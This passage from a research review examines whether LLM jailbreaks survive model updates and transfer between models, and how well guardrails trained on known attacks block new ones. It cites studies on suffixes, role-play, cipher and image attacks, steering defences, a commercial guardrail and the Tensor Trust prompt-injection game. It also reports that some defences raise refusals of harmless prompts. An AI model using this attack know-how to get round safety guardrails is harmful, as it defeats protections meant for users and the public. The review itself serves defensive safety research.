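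The first set of rates is a better measure of the whole guardrail, because an attacker who gets no reply has failed. The second is a better measure of what the model does once it answers. A provider could improve the first set without changing the second by withholding replies more often, but this would probably also increase over-refusal.

The results also give some evidence on whether an update makes an attacker search longer. Against both Fable models, slightly more than half of the successful tree searches succeeded at the first step. The search stopped after three steps, so it would miss jailbreaks that take hours to find, such as those the UK AI Security Institute measured.

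### Combining the two kinds of test

The drop in each attack's success rate between versions is better evidence of whether a guardrail is narrow than the success rates themselves. A search will usually beat a fixed list of prompts even if the guardrail is broad, because it makes many attempts and keeps the best. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the human-written templates stopped working entirely, while the language-model searches lost about a tenth of their success rate. The GPT-3.5 alias showed a similar split in February 2024. If these updates had taught the models to refuse harmful requests in any wording, the searches should have lost much more.

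The comparison is less useful for explaining why the searches still work. They may exploit the same general weakness across versions or find a new quirk in each one. To find out which, researchers would have to sort the successful prompts by attack family and check whether the same ideas recur. Most of these studies classify searches by method, such as mutation or rewriting, which gives little information about the ideas behind the successful prompts.

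Some updates made both old prompts and new searches for jailbreaks less successful. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 is one example, and Llama 3.1's resistance to the random search is another. These gains count against the claim that providers only block known prompts, but they did not always last. GPT-3.5 lost some of its gain in the next snapshot, and Fable 5.1 appears to have been easier to persuade than Fable 5. One version's resistance to a new search is therefore weak evidence that its successor will resist jailbreaks, and the failure of old prompts on that successor is even weaker evidence.

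## Whether the same jailbreak works on different models

A jailbreak transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Jailbreaks that exploit general features of language models should transfer often, especially between similar models, while most that exploit one model's quirks should fail on other models. Successive versions of a model are usually more alike than models from different companies, so the effect of similarity on transfer also matters for whether jailbreaks still work after an update.

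### Measuring strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea on 20 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, all from before 2025. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (a fully helpful answer to the harmful request). Because a model can reply differently to the same prompt each time, the researchers summarised the ten scores in two ways:

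strength = mean of the ten scores

success = highest of the ten scores

Suppose seven replies score 0, two score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. The strength is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.19, and the success is 0.9. This jailbreak usually fails, but a patient attacker could get a harmful answer from it.

To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues looked at how each one represents harmless prompts. A prompt's representation is the list of activations it produces in a model. Comparing these lists directly between models makes little sense, because they can differ in length and arrangement. The researchers instead found each prompt's nearest neighbours within each model, which are the prompts with the closest representations. They then checked how far the two models agreed:

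similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in at least one

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour for each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Restaurant review | Poem | Bread recipe |
| Poem | Restaurant review | Restaurant review |

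The models share three of the five distinct links, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The real measure used 10,000 prompts with 100 neighbours each. Angell and colleagues took the representations from four fifths of the way through each model's layers because that depth predicted transfer best. This choice probably makes the relationship look a little stronger than it would on new models.

### Similar models have similar weaknesses

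Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would work on another (the target), for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models. They counted a prompt as working if its success score on the target was at least 0.5. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For each two models, they averaged the AUROCs from the two directions.

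No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer on this measure. Less similar pairs varied widely, and some also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six such models (15 pairs), and three of them were 70-billion-parameter releases of Llama.

AUROC compares rankings and does not show how many jailbreaks work, so transfer by this measure can be strong even when the new guardrail is much better. Suppose 1,000 prompts work on an old version of a model, and an update blocks all but the 50 strongest. Strength on the old version would predict success on the new one perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even though the update had stopped 95% of the jailbreaks.

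### What similarity implies for successive releases

The 20 models include six pairs of consecutive releases of the same size, such as the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. None of the pairs are Qwen models, which all belong to one generation. Angell and colleagues pooled these pairs with all the others, so their main result is not specifically about updates. They also averaged jailbreak transfer in both directions, although only transfer from the old release to the new one matters for an update.

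If an update hardly changes a model's representations, the general finding suggests that the jailbreaks that still work will mostly be the ones that were strongest before, but not that most old jailbreaks will still work. When Angell (2026) presented the research in a talk, a listener pointed out that a model would have almost the same representations before and after refusal training, but would refuse very differently. Angell accepted that one could construct such exceptions, but argued that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity for this purpose, which makes the correlation more impressive.

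That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the listener's example is close to what a safety update does. A developer can change when a model refuses without much changing how it represents a recipe or a poem, and can add a separate filter without changing the model.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) provides some evidence on successive releases, using a harmless behaviour, answering in German. It describes a search for suffixes that make a model do this, and tests of the same suffixes on related models. Each percentage is the share of 20 prompts that the model answered in German.

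| Model used in the search | Result on that model | Result on an earlier release of similar size | Result on a larger model of the same release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 65% (Gemma-1.1-2B) | 5% (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 95% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 60% (Qwen3-4B) |

Models have no safety reason to resist answering in German, so these tests mostly don't measure guardrails. They show that even an odd string of text found by a search can work on two releases, and that a change of size can matter more than a change of release. But the tests moved suffixes from newer models to older ones, the opposite of what happens in an update.

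An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), used harmful requests and tested an older model's jailbreaks on a newer model, with a different result. Prompts from two automated searches against Llama-2-7B almost never worked on the next generation, Llama-3-8B. They also almost never worked on the larger Llama-2-13B, so the new release may not have been the reason they failed.

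### Making one model imitate another

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause. Models in the same family often share training data, and their developers may use the same safety methods. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). They used three pairs from different families:

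1. They collected the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions.
2. They added 5,120 refusals of harmful requests, all written by the student before the training.
3. They trained the student on both sets for a single pass.
4. They tested whether jailbreaks that were strong on the student also worked on the teacher.

The student never saw how the teacher answered a harmful request or a jailbreak. Its training also included the student's own refusals because, according to Angell's talk, training on the harmless answers alone removed its guardrail.

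Similarity rose most when Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, in which Qwen2.5-7B imitated Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B imitated Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the rise came early in training.

To measure transfer, the researchers selected the prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold, then averaged those prompts' success scores on the teacher. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. With the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, transfer increased in all three pairs at every threshold.

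The transfer rate rose because the set of prompts that were strong on the student changed. The teacher had not changed, so each fixed prompt was as effective on it as before. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 30 of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 30%. If the student becomes resistant to 40 of the 70 that fail on the teacher, the rate rises to 30 out of 60, or 50%. A prompt's success on the student is then a better predictor of its success on the teacher.

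Angell described a case of this in his talk. A well-known role-play template had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B but worked poorly on Llama-3.1-8B. After Qwen imitated Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the template too, so imitation can pass on resistance to a jailbreak as well as vulnerability to one.

The researchers also searched for new suffixes against each student before and after distillation, so this time the teacher faced different prompts. In every comparison, the suffixes made for the distilled students worked better on the teacher than those made for the same students before distillation. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50% in relative terms for a larger pair, and greater still for the largest.

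These experiments are better causal evidence than the correlation because the researchers deliberately changed the student while keeping the teacher fixed. They show that imitating harmless answers increases transfer. They are less conclusive about whether similar representations are the reason, since the training also changed the student's style and refusals. Similarity and transfer did not rise in step, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

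It would help to have a control in which the student imitated an unrelated third model. If jailbreaks then also transferred better to the original teacher, the extra training itself would be a likelier explanation than similarity to that teacher. The 2025 paper described the effect as causal, but the abstract of the published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), says that distillation "systematically increases transfer".

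Distillation between models in the same family had almost no effect on their similarity, perhaps because they had already learned from the same data or from one another. The causal evidence therefore comes from models in different families, not from successive versions of one model.

### Suffixes that did not transfer

The best-known cases of jailbreaks failing to transfer between models involve adversarial suffixes. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) searched for suffixes on 13 open models that are now outdated. For each suffix, they measured the resilience gap, counting negative values as zero.

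Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco models worked on a few other models but had an average gap of zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models. They transferred least to models whose safety training used preferences between replies, and more easily to models trained only on example replies. Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B did not reliably work on Llama-2-13B, or vice versa, even though both are from the same family and release.

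The Llama 2 suffixes were weak even on the models they came from, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Angell and colleagues' finding about similar models. On Llama-2-13B, the average gap for suffixes made for that model was only 4 points, and two of the three searches produced a suffix that got no harmful replies. If a jailbreak fails on its source model, its failure on another model is hardly a test of transfer. Angell and colleagues' results also suggest that such weak jailbreaks would transfer poorly.

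Meade and colleagues also ran an imitation experiment, with a less encouraging result than the role-play case. They trained the Llama 2 base model on replies from its safety-trained chat version. The copy gave harmful replies to an average of only 0.2% of plain requests, but a new suffix search broke it within a few steps. It had learned to refuse, but not to resist suffixes as well as the original. Developers who train a new version on an old one's replies could have the same problem.

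*Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) identified three properties that correlate with successful transfer. All three relate to a model's refusal direction, an internal pattern associated with refusing. One is how strongly a request activates this pattern without a suffix. Similarity in meaning between prompts was only weakly related to transfer. This suggests that an update could defeat an old suffix by making the model refuse the underlying request more firmly, even if the model learned nothing about the suffix.

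### Images that stopped working after more training

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 models that accept images as well as text. They adjusted the pixels of an image until it made a model answer many different harmful requests. The images always worked on the model they were optimised against but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision component or language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once did not make it more effective on models outside the group.

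Schaeffer and colleagues then tested models that were almost copies of each other. When they trained otherwise identical models on additional data, an image made for the original raised the average harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. When one model was trained in one stage and the other in two, the image did not transfer.

Their test on later checkpoints is the closest to an update. They made an image for a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it after the same model had gone through the data three times. The score fell from about 87.5% to about 40%, against a baseline of about 30% without the attack. Only about a sixth of the image's original effect remained:

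(40 − 30) ÷ (87.5 − 30) = 17%

The additional training used the same data and was not meant to stop the image from working, so this is direct evidence that a jailbreak can fail after an update even if nobody has tried to block it. The image lost its effect gradually and transferred better to checkpoints trained for only a quarter or a half of another pass over the data, so such a jailbreak might still work after a small update.

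An attacker with access to enough similar models could overcome much of this fragility. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against eight near-copies of a target model, and it worked almost as well as possible on every target except the model with two training stages. Similarly, a jailbreak that works on several old versions may be more likely to work on the next one than a jailbreak that works only on the latest. But the near-copies differed less than many releases do, and the attack used images rather than text.

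### Why the kind of attack matters

Image jailbreaks may transfer badly because they act on a model's internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on these representations, which each model arranges in its own way, from attacks on the input, which all models receive in the same form. For example, suppose model A stores a number x as x and outputs it, while model B stores x as −x and reverses the sign before output. Both output x. Adding 3 to the input raises both outputs by 3, but adding 3 to the stored number raises A's output by 3 and lowers B's by 3.

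In experiments, attacks on the internal representations of language models jailbroke the models they targeted but did not work on others. An optimised image may behave like this kind of attack, because an image reaches the language part of a model as a set of internal numbers. Such attacks on vision-language models did transfer between models that arranged those numbers in sufficiently similar ways.

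A suffix is ordinary input text, so this distinction does not explain why suffixes fail. Jailbreaks also differ in how closely the attacker has fitted them to one model. A suffix search uses the model's internal calculations to choose each token, so the suffix it finds may depend on details that another model lacks. Role-play relies on abilities that most chat models have, such as following instructions and staying in character.

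In the published version of Angell and colleagues' study, role-play jailbreaks transferred far more often than encoded requests. The researchers attribute this difference to quirks in how particular models handle ciphers. Some target models may also have been unable to read the encoded requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The studies tested different kinds of attack, which makes the successes and failures of transfer easier to reconcile. Angell and colleagues used a broad mixture of strategies, including many in ordinary language, whereas Meade and colleagues studied only suffixes and Schaeffer and colleagues only images. But the kind of attack is an imperfect predictor of transfer. The role-play template that Qwen learned to refuse had worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models, while the German suffix worked just as well on an earlier Qwen release as on the model it came from.

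Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw than mismatched generalisation, in which safety training fails to generalise. Their results do not rule out this simpler explanation, because models with similar pretraining and safety training would probably have gaps in the same places, and jailbreaks would then transfer between them.

### Transfer and survival after an update

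A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may still fail after an update. The provider may have had months before the update to collect the jailbreak and train against it, while another company whose model researchers test may never have seen it. The templates that users wrote for ChatGPT in 2023 worked on several other developers' models, but most of the templates failed on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5.

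A jailbreak's failure on every rival model also doesn't show that it will fail on later versions of the original model. It may depend on a quirk that the provider leaves in place for several releases, especially if the updates are small.

Which jailbreaks survive an update can be more informative than how many survive. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest old jailbreaks should be the most likely to keep working after an update that leaves the model's representations mostly unchanged and does not target particular prompts. But on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5, the best templates failed and a few obscure ones survived. This is a further sign that OpenAI was responding to well-known templates, although it may also have changed the model's representations enough to change which jailbreaks work best on it.

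## Whether a guardrail updated on known attacks stops new ones

Outsiders do not know which jailbreaks OpenAI used when it updated GPT-3.5, so they can only guess from the results whether the new guardrail overfitted, meaning it learned details of particular attacks that do not help it block others. Researchers who train a guardrail themselves can test it on attacks they left out of its training.

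### Training on one family and testing on the others

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an existing defence stops families of attacks it wasn't trained on. Using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from before 2025, they trained the defence on one attack family, then on two, three and finally all six, and tested each version against all six.

The defence, AlphaSteer, is a form of safety steering, which leaves a model's weights alone and alters its activations as it runs. The simplest kind of steering adds the same correction to every prompt:

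new activation = old activation + strength × (average for refused harmful requests − average for answered harmless prompts)

Steering a model's activations towards refusal can make it refuse almost anything if the steering is strong enough. AlphaSteer instead learns from examples when to intervene, so the choice of training attacks matters.

Of the six attack families, one searches for suffixes, two alter long templates, two use a language model to rewrite the prompt, and one works from a few examples. The scores below rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful and precise the replies were, so they are not quite attack success rates. The scores for the two rewriting methods are averaged.

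| Families in training | Suffix search | Template evolution | Template mutation | Rewriting by a model | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 64.2 | 40.6 |
| Suffix search | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 39.9 | 18.8 |
| Suffix search and template evolution | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 16.7 |
| Those two and template mutation | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 |

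The version trained only on suffixes scored 8.8 on suffixes and averaged 32.3 on the other five families. Adding two more families to the training lowered the average on the remaining three only to 29.6. These averages cover different families, but the three families left out until the last version show the same pattern. Their average went from 32.8 to 30.8 to 29.6, then dropped to 7.2 once the researchers trained on them.

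Training on one family of attacks helped little even against a related family. Chen and colleagues class template evolution and template mutation together as long-template attacks, yet training on template evolution lowered the score on template mutation by less than three points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence mainly memorised corrections for the attacks it had seen. Their results support a milder conclusion, because without any defence the same three families averaged 56.3. Training on suffixes alone therefore achieved almost half the reduction that training on all six achieved:

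(56.3 − 32.8) ÷ (56.3 − 7.2) = 48%

The next two families raised this only to 54%. Perhaps most of the initial gain came from making the model refuse harmful requests in general, and had little to do with suffixes. The published comparison doesn't include a version trained on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, which would have tested this. The experiment also covers only one defence on one old model, and the researchers were using it to argue for their own method.

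### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Their method uses no jailbreak prompts in training. It simulates the effect of a jailbreak inside the model:

1. The researchers record the activations that plain harmful requests produce when the model refuses them.
2. They search for changes to an early layer that have large, consistent effects on a later one. They do not specify what the effects should be, but many of these changes turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Of 512 found for the Mistral model, an average of 267 did so for any given request.
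3. They adjust the changes to produce activations that the current defence corrects badly.
4. They train the defence on those activations and return to step 3.

The defence itself is a small network that gives each activation a score, with refusals scoring highest. When the model is in use, the defence moves an activation uphill in several steps:

new activation = old activation + step size × slope of the score

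Training keeps the slope almost flat around harmless prompts, so their activations hardly move. The attack scores in the table are averages over the six families, and over-refusal is the share of harmless but sensitive-looking questions that the model refused.

| Model | Defence | Attack score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 14.9 | 7.4% |
| | AlphaSteer | 5.4 | 24.4% |
| | Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0 | 16.6% |
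| Mistral 7B | None | 59.7 | 1.7% |
| | AlphaSteer, trained on all six families | 5.9 | 25.6% |
| | Simulated jailbreaks | 5.3 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 33.3 | 4.6% |
| | AlphaSteer | 4.5 | 25.5% |
| | Simulated jailbreaks | 4.5 | 23.3% |

On the Mistral model, the defence trained on simulated jailbreaks did slightly better than AlphaSteer, even though AlphaSteer had trained on all six attack families and the defence had trained on none of them. This is good evidence that a guardrail does not have to learn each family separately. However, the defence also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions that look sensitive, raising its refusals from almost none to a fifth.

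The researchers also ran a new suffix search against the defended Mistral model. The score rose from 7.1 to 12.6, and to 15.5 when the search could use the defence's own calculations. Both are still far below the 63.3 without a defence. They did not repeat the other five attacks in this way.

When the researchers simulated only one kind of activation, which made the model open its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, the defence covered fewer families and its average score stopped improving earlier.

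### A detector tested on later jailbreaks

The new attacks that a deployed guardrail faces may resemble old ones more closely than a held-out family does. Piet and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks and harmless prompts from February to December 2023, arranged by date. The 19,650 harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations over the same months. Most of the jailbreaks were templates without a request, so the researchers put a different harmful request into each one to keep a detector from doing well by memorising the requests.

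The detector, a small Llama model trained on the first month of data, missed more jailbreaks over time when it was left unchanged. Retraining it every week on its own predictions prevented most of the decline. In the final month, with the threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in a thousand, the unchanged detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Over the whole period, retraining on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own predictions.

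Retraining without human labels worked only if the detector was already good. When the researchers labelled just one week of data at the start, the results were much less impressive (here the threshold allowed three false alarms per thousand harmless prompts):

| Retraining | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| None | 95.5% |
| Monthly, on its own labels | 95.6% |
| Weekly, on its own labels | 97.3% |
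| Weekly, on human labels | 99.8% |

At a looser threshold of one false alarm per hundred, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels did slightly worse than no retraining (97.5% versus 98.0%).

Despite a good start and frequent retraining, the detector missed most successful attacks from unfamiliar families. Piet and colleagues generated prompts with two automated search methods absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful replies, the retrained detector caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. Retraining the detector on its own labels could make this worse, because each attack it missed would be labelled harmless in the next round of training.

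The researchers then built a monitor that looks for what a jailbreak does:

1. If a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the request from the text around it.
2. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into that text and sends them to a test model.
3. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the text as a jailbreak.

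The monitor caught 51% of the successful prompts from one unfamiliar method and 79% from the other. On the ordinary dataset, it caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but far better on new ones. Because it runs after the model has replied, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for human analysts rather than to block them.

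The family gap in this study comes from attacks and a detector that are now old, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector. Both limitations are smaller in the next study, because it follows a guardrail that customers were using in 2026.

### Six updates to a production guardrail

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail that screens prompts and replies for other companies' chat models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the guardrail from version v0, deployed on 30 March 2026, through six updates to v6. Each update responded to a threat that had got past the guardrail in customer traffic.

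Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, putting them into mathematical notation, and role-play. The other three were kinds of harmful content the guardrail had not learned to recognise: false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

For each update, Sangfor's staff confirmed the threat and supplied a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. When the threat was a new jailbreak technique, the models applied it to requests from ten categories of harm and to harmless requests, so that the guardrail would not learn to block the technique itself. The system kept every example that the current guardrail misclassified or classified with low confidence, and some easier ones. It then trained a new version from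 the base model on these and all earlier examples.

Ming and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when a guardrail misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false alarms)

The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with the threats in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | v0 | Last version before its own update | First version trained on it | v6 |
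|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

#### Help against later threats

Earlier updates helped a little against later threats. Five earlier updates raised the guardrail's score on the mathematical notation jailbreak by 10.7 points, and the update that used examples of it added another 28.3. Two of those five covered other jailbreak techniques and contributed almost nothing to the earlier gain, with training on classical Chinese lowering the score by half a point and training on role-play raising it by two.

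The weak carry-over to false territorial claims is less informative about jailbreaks. These claims were written in ordinary language, and the guardrail missed them because it had not learned that they counted as harmful, which training it to recognise disguised requests would not have fixed.

The scores before each update probably understate how well the guardrail handled new threats. Sangfor chose threats that had got past it, so the series would omit any new technique that an earlier update had already enabled the guardrail to block.

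#### New attacks in the same family

Within a family, the updates worked well on attacks from other sources. Ming and colleagues tested each of the three jailbreak techniques with prompts from a published attack of the same kind, none of which they had used in training. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so there can be no false alarms and the F1 score converts directly into the share of attacks caught:

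share caught = F1 ÷ (2 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction

| Technique | Caught before its update | Caught after its update |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 60% | 89% |
| Role-play | 80% | 96% |
| Mathematical notation | 63% | 86% |

The result agrees with *Rapid Response* by Peng and colleagues. Their best defence, also trained on imitations of a few observed jailbreaks, stopped most variants of the same attack strategies. The same general approach gave much less protection against the later Sangfor threats, which fall outside the known attack family.

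#### Earlier protection and false alarms

The updates did little harm to earlier protection. No threat's score fell by more than 1.5 points after its own update, and scores on six general safety tests were mostly a little higher at v6 than at v0. This was partly because Sangfor's rules barred it from deploying a version that lost more than five points on any earlier threat. Training each version on all the earlier examples also helped.

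False alarms fell in the two cases for which Ming and colleagues give separate rates. On gambling, v0 caught 42.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless ones. The version trained on gambling caught 98.9% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. On role-play, v0 caught 97.4% of harmful prompts, but only because it blocked most role-play prompts, including 66.9% of the harmless ones. The update barely changed the catch rate and cut false alarms to 1.7%.

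The role-play result shows that an attack success rate can easily mislead. If judged only by the attacks it stopped, v0 would have seemed to need no update, but it was treating role-play itself as a sign of harm. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 seems to have done the same with known templates. The new version learned from the harmless role-play examples to distinguish harmless role-play from attacks.

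The mix of training examples affected how often the new version wrongly blocked harmless prompts. When Ming and colleagues trained only on the gambling examples that the old guardrail had got wrong or was unsure about, the rate was 8.8% instead of 1.5%. They do not report how often each version blocked ordinary customer traffic, so the effect of all six updates on everyday over-refusal is unknown.

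### The same attack before and after a defence changed

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who did not run the steering experiment, studied thousands of small changes that players of an online game made to their defences. The attacks were prompt injections, in which someone plants hostile instructions in a model's input to override the instructions it already has. They aimed to make the model grant access to an account, not answer a harmful request, so the results apply only indirectly to jailbreaks.

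In the game Tensor Trust, players protected virtual bank accounts by writing instructions for a chat model from 2023, and tried to break into one another's accounts. Players whose accounts were broken into could read the attack that had worked. Most who then changed their defence rewrote the instructions, much as a provider might revise a model's system instructions after a reported jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues measured how much less often the attack worked after the change. Attacks can also become less effective for other reasons, so the researchers subtracted the change in the same attack's success against other players over the same period. They did this first for the identical text and then for groups of increasingly different texts. They measured similarity by dividing the number of five-character sequences found in both texts by the number found in either.

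| Texts counted as the same attack | Fall in success, relative to other defenders |
|---|---|
| Identical | 47.4 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 37.8 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 24.5 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 16.5 points |

The protection seems to fade quickly as the wording changes, but this may be because the reworded attacks were already weaker. Before the update, later attempts with the identical text succeeded 86% of the time, while all texts with a similarity of at least 0.6 succeeded 52% of the time. After it, the rates were 36% and 22%. Both fell by about 58% of their starting value, so on this measure the new defences handled reworded copies about as well as the original. The match is only approximate, because these simpler rates come from partly different break-ins before and after the update, and the wider group includes the identical texts.

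After players changed their defences, the identical text of the attack that had prompted the change still worked more than a third of the time. Players also chose when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to attack again, so the timing was not random.

These groups are much narrower than the attack families in the other studies. A research assistant compared pairs of texts within the 0.6 groups and judged every pair to be edited copies. The study therefore shows how far protection extends across rewordings, but not whether it extends to new texts built on the same idea.

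### How far protection spreads

Guardrails trained on known attacks usually stop rewordings of those attacks and, if the training examples are varied enough, most new attacks from the same family. They also give some protection against other families, but much less. On the Mistral model, training on other families gave about half the benefit of training on all six. On Sangfor's mathematical attacks, the five earlier updates gave about a quarter of the total improvement. The two figures use different measures, but both show that training on some families only partly protects against others.

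This limit applies to training on collected attacks and may not apply to guardrails in general. The defence trained on simulated jailbreaks did well on six families it had never seen, and Anthropic's classifiers, designed from the start to generalise, blocked most unfamiliar disguises on one subject. A provider that trains against reported jailbreaks one family at a time should expect the next family to get through more often.

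Such a provider can partly make up for this by updating quickly. Sangfor faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and its automated system handled 14. The updates studied in detail took 16 to 24 hours each, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language.

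## How measurement can create or hide a difference between versions

Because of measurement errors, two versions of a model with equally good guardrails can have very different attack success rates, and a much better guardrail can have the same rate as the one it replaced. Depending on the error, readers may wrongly conclude that jailbreaks exploit lasting general weaknesses, that jailbreaks and their fixes are specific to one version, or that newer guardrails stop unfamiliar attacks.

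### Judges that count different things

Huang and colleagues compared automated judges on 330 replies that GPT-4o mini gave to jailbreak prompts. They left out replies with stock refusal phrases, which most judges get right, and counted a reply as a success only if it answered the original question completely. By that standard, 73 of the 330 replies (22.1%) were successes.

The accuracy of the eight existing judges ranged from 29.1% to 80.9%. Their effect on a success rate is easier to see from two other published figures, recall (the share of real successes that the judge catches) and precision (the share of the replies it flags that are real successes):

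reported success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision

The last column of this table applies the formula to some of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues' judge | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GPT-4 judge, run on GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 75.3% | 42% |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained for the task | 80.3% | 84.9% | 35% |
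| StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a reply is | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| A list of refusal phrases followed by a safety classifier | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues' own judge | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the replies were failures. The judge with a recall of 0% was right 77.9% of the time by calling every reply a failure. Shen and colleagues' judge also caught none of the successes when Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini, a model released after Shen and colleagues' tests. It must have worked differently in those tests, where it counted most attempts on the older GPT-3.5 snapshots as successes.

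Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Chu and colleagues' judge counts any relevant reply that gives some of the requested information or expresses willingness to help. It therefore counted as successes 233 of the 257 replies that Huang and colleagues had labelled as failures.

A judge that labels harmless replies as harmful can make equally effective guardrails look different. Suppose two versions each give 200 harmful answers to 1,000 jailbreak prompts. The old version refuses the other 800 outright, while the new one refuses 400 and gives harmless information to the other 400. If a judge with the error rates of Chu and colleagues' judge recognised all the outright refusals, it would report harmful answers to about 20% of prompts for the old version and 56% for the new one, even though only the style of the safe replies had changed.

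The same judge can hide a real improvement:

measured difference = (share of successes caught − share of failures wrongly flagged) × real difference

For Chu and colleagues' judge on these 330 replies, the part in brackets is 98.6% − 90.7%, or about 8%. If the share of harmful answers among such replies fell by 50 percentage points, the share the judge labelled harmful would fall by only about 4. This weakens the team's finding from the three Llama releases that most automated searches worked almost as well on Llama 3.1 as on Llama 2. Some of that apparent persistence may come from replies that sounded willing but gave little help.

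The judge did better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a September 2026 preprint by Yujie Mu, an independent researcher. Mu tested six judges on the 330 replies and on 400 others that included refusals. The lowest F1 score on the 400 was 81.2%. For the 400, Mu counted partial answers as successes, which is closer to Chu and colleagues' definition.

Mu also ran five of the judges on a newer Qwen model, and StrongREJECT's accuracy on the 330 replies was 93.0% instead of 80.9%. Based on the published scores, it would have reported a success rate of about 24%, compared with 8% in Huang and colleagues' test. The replies were the same, so the difference came from the judge model or its settings. A researcher who switched to a better judge model between testing an old version and a new one could therefore record a threefold increase in successful jailbreaks even if both versions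 behaved the same. Using a judge that misses most successes makes a guardrail seem to stop unfamiliar attacks that actually get through.

### Replies that vary between attempts

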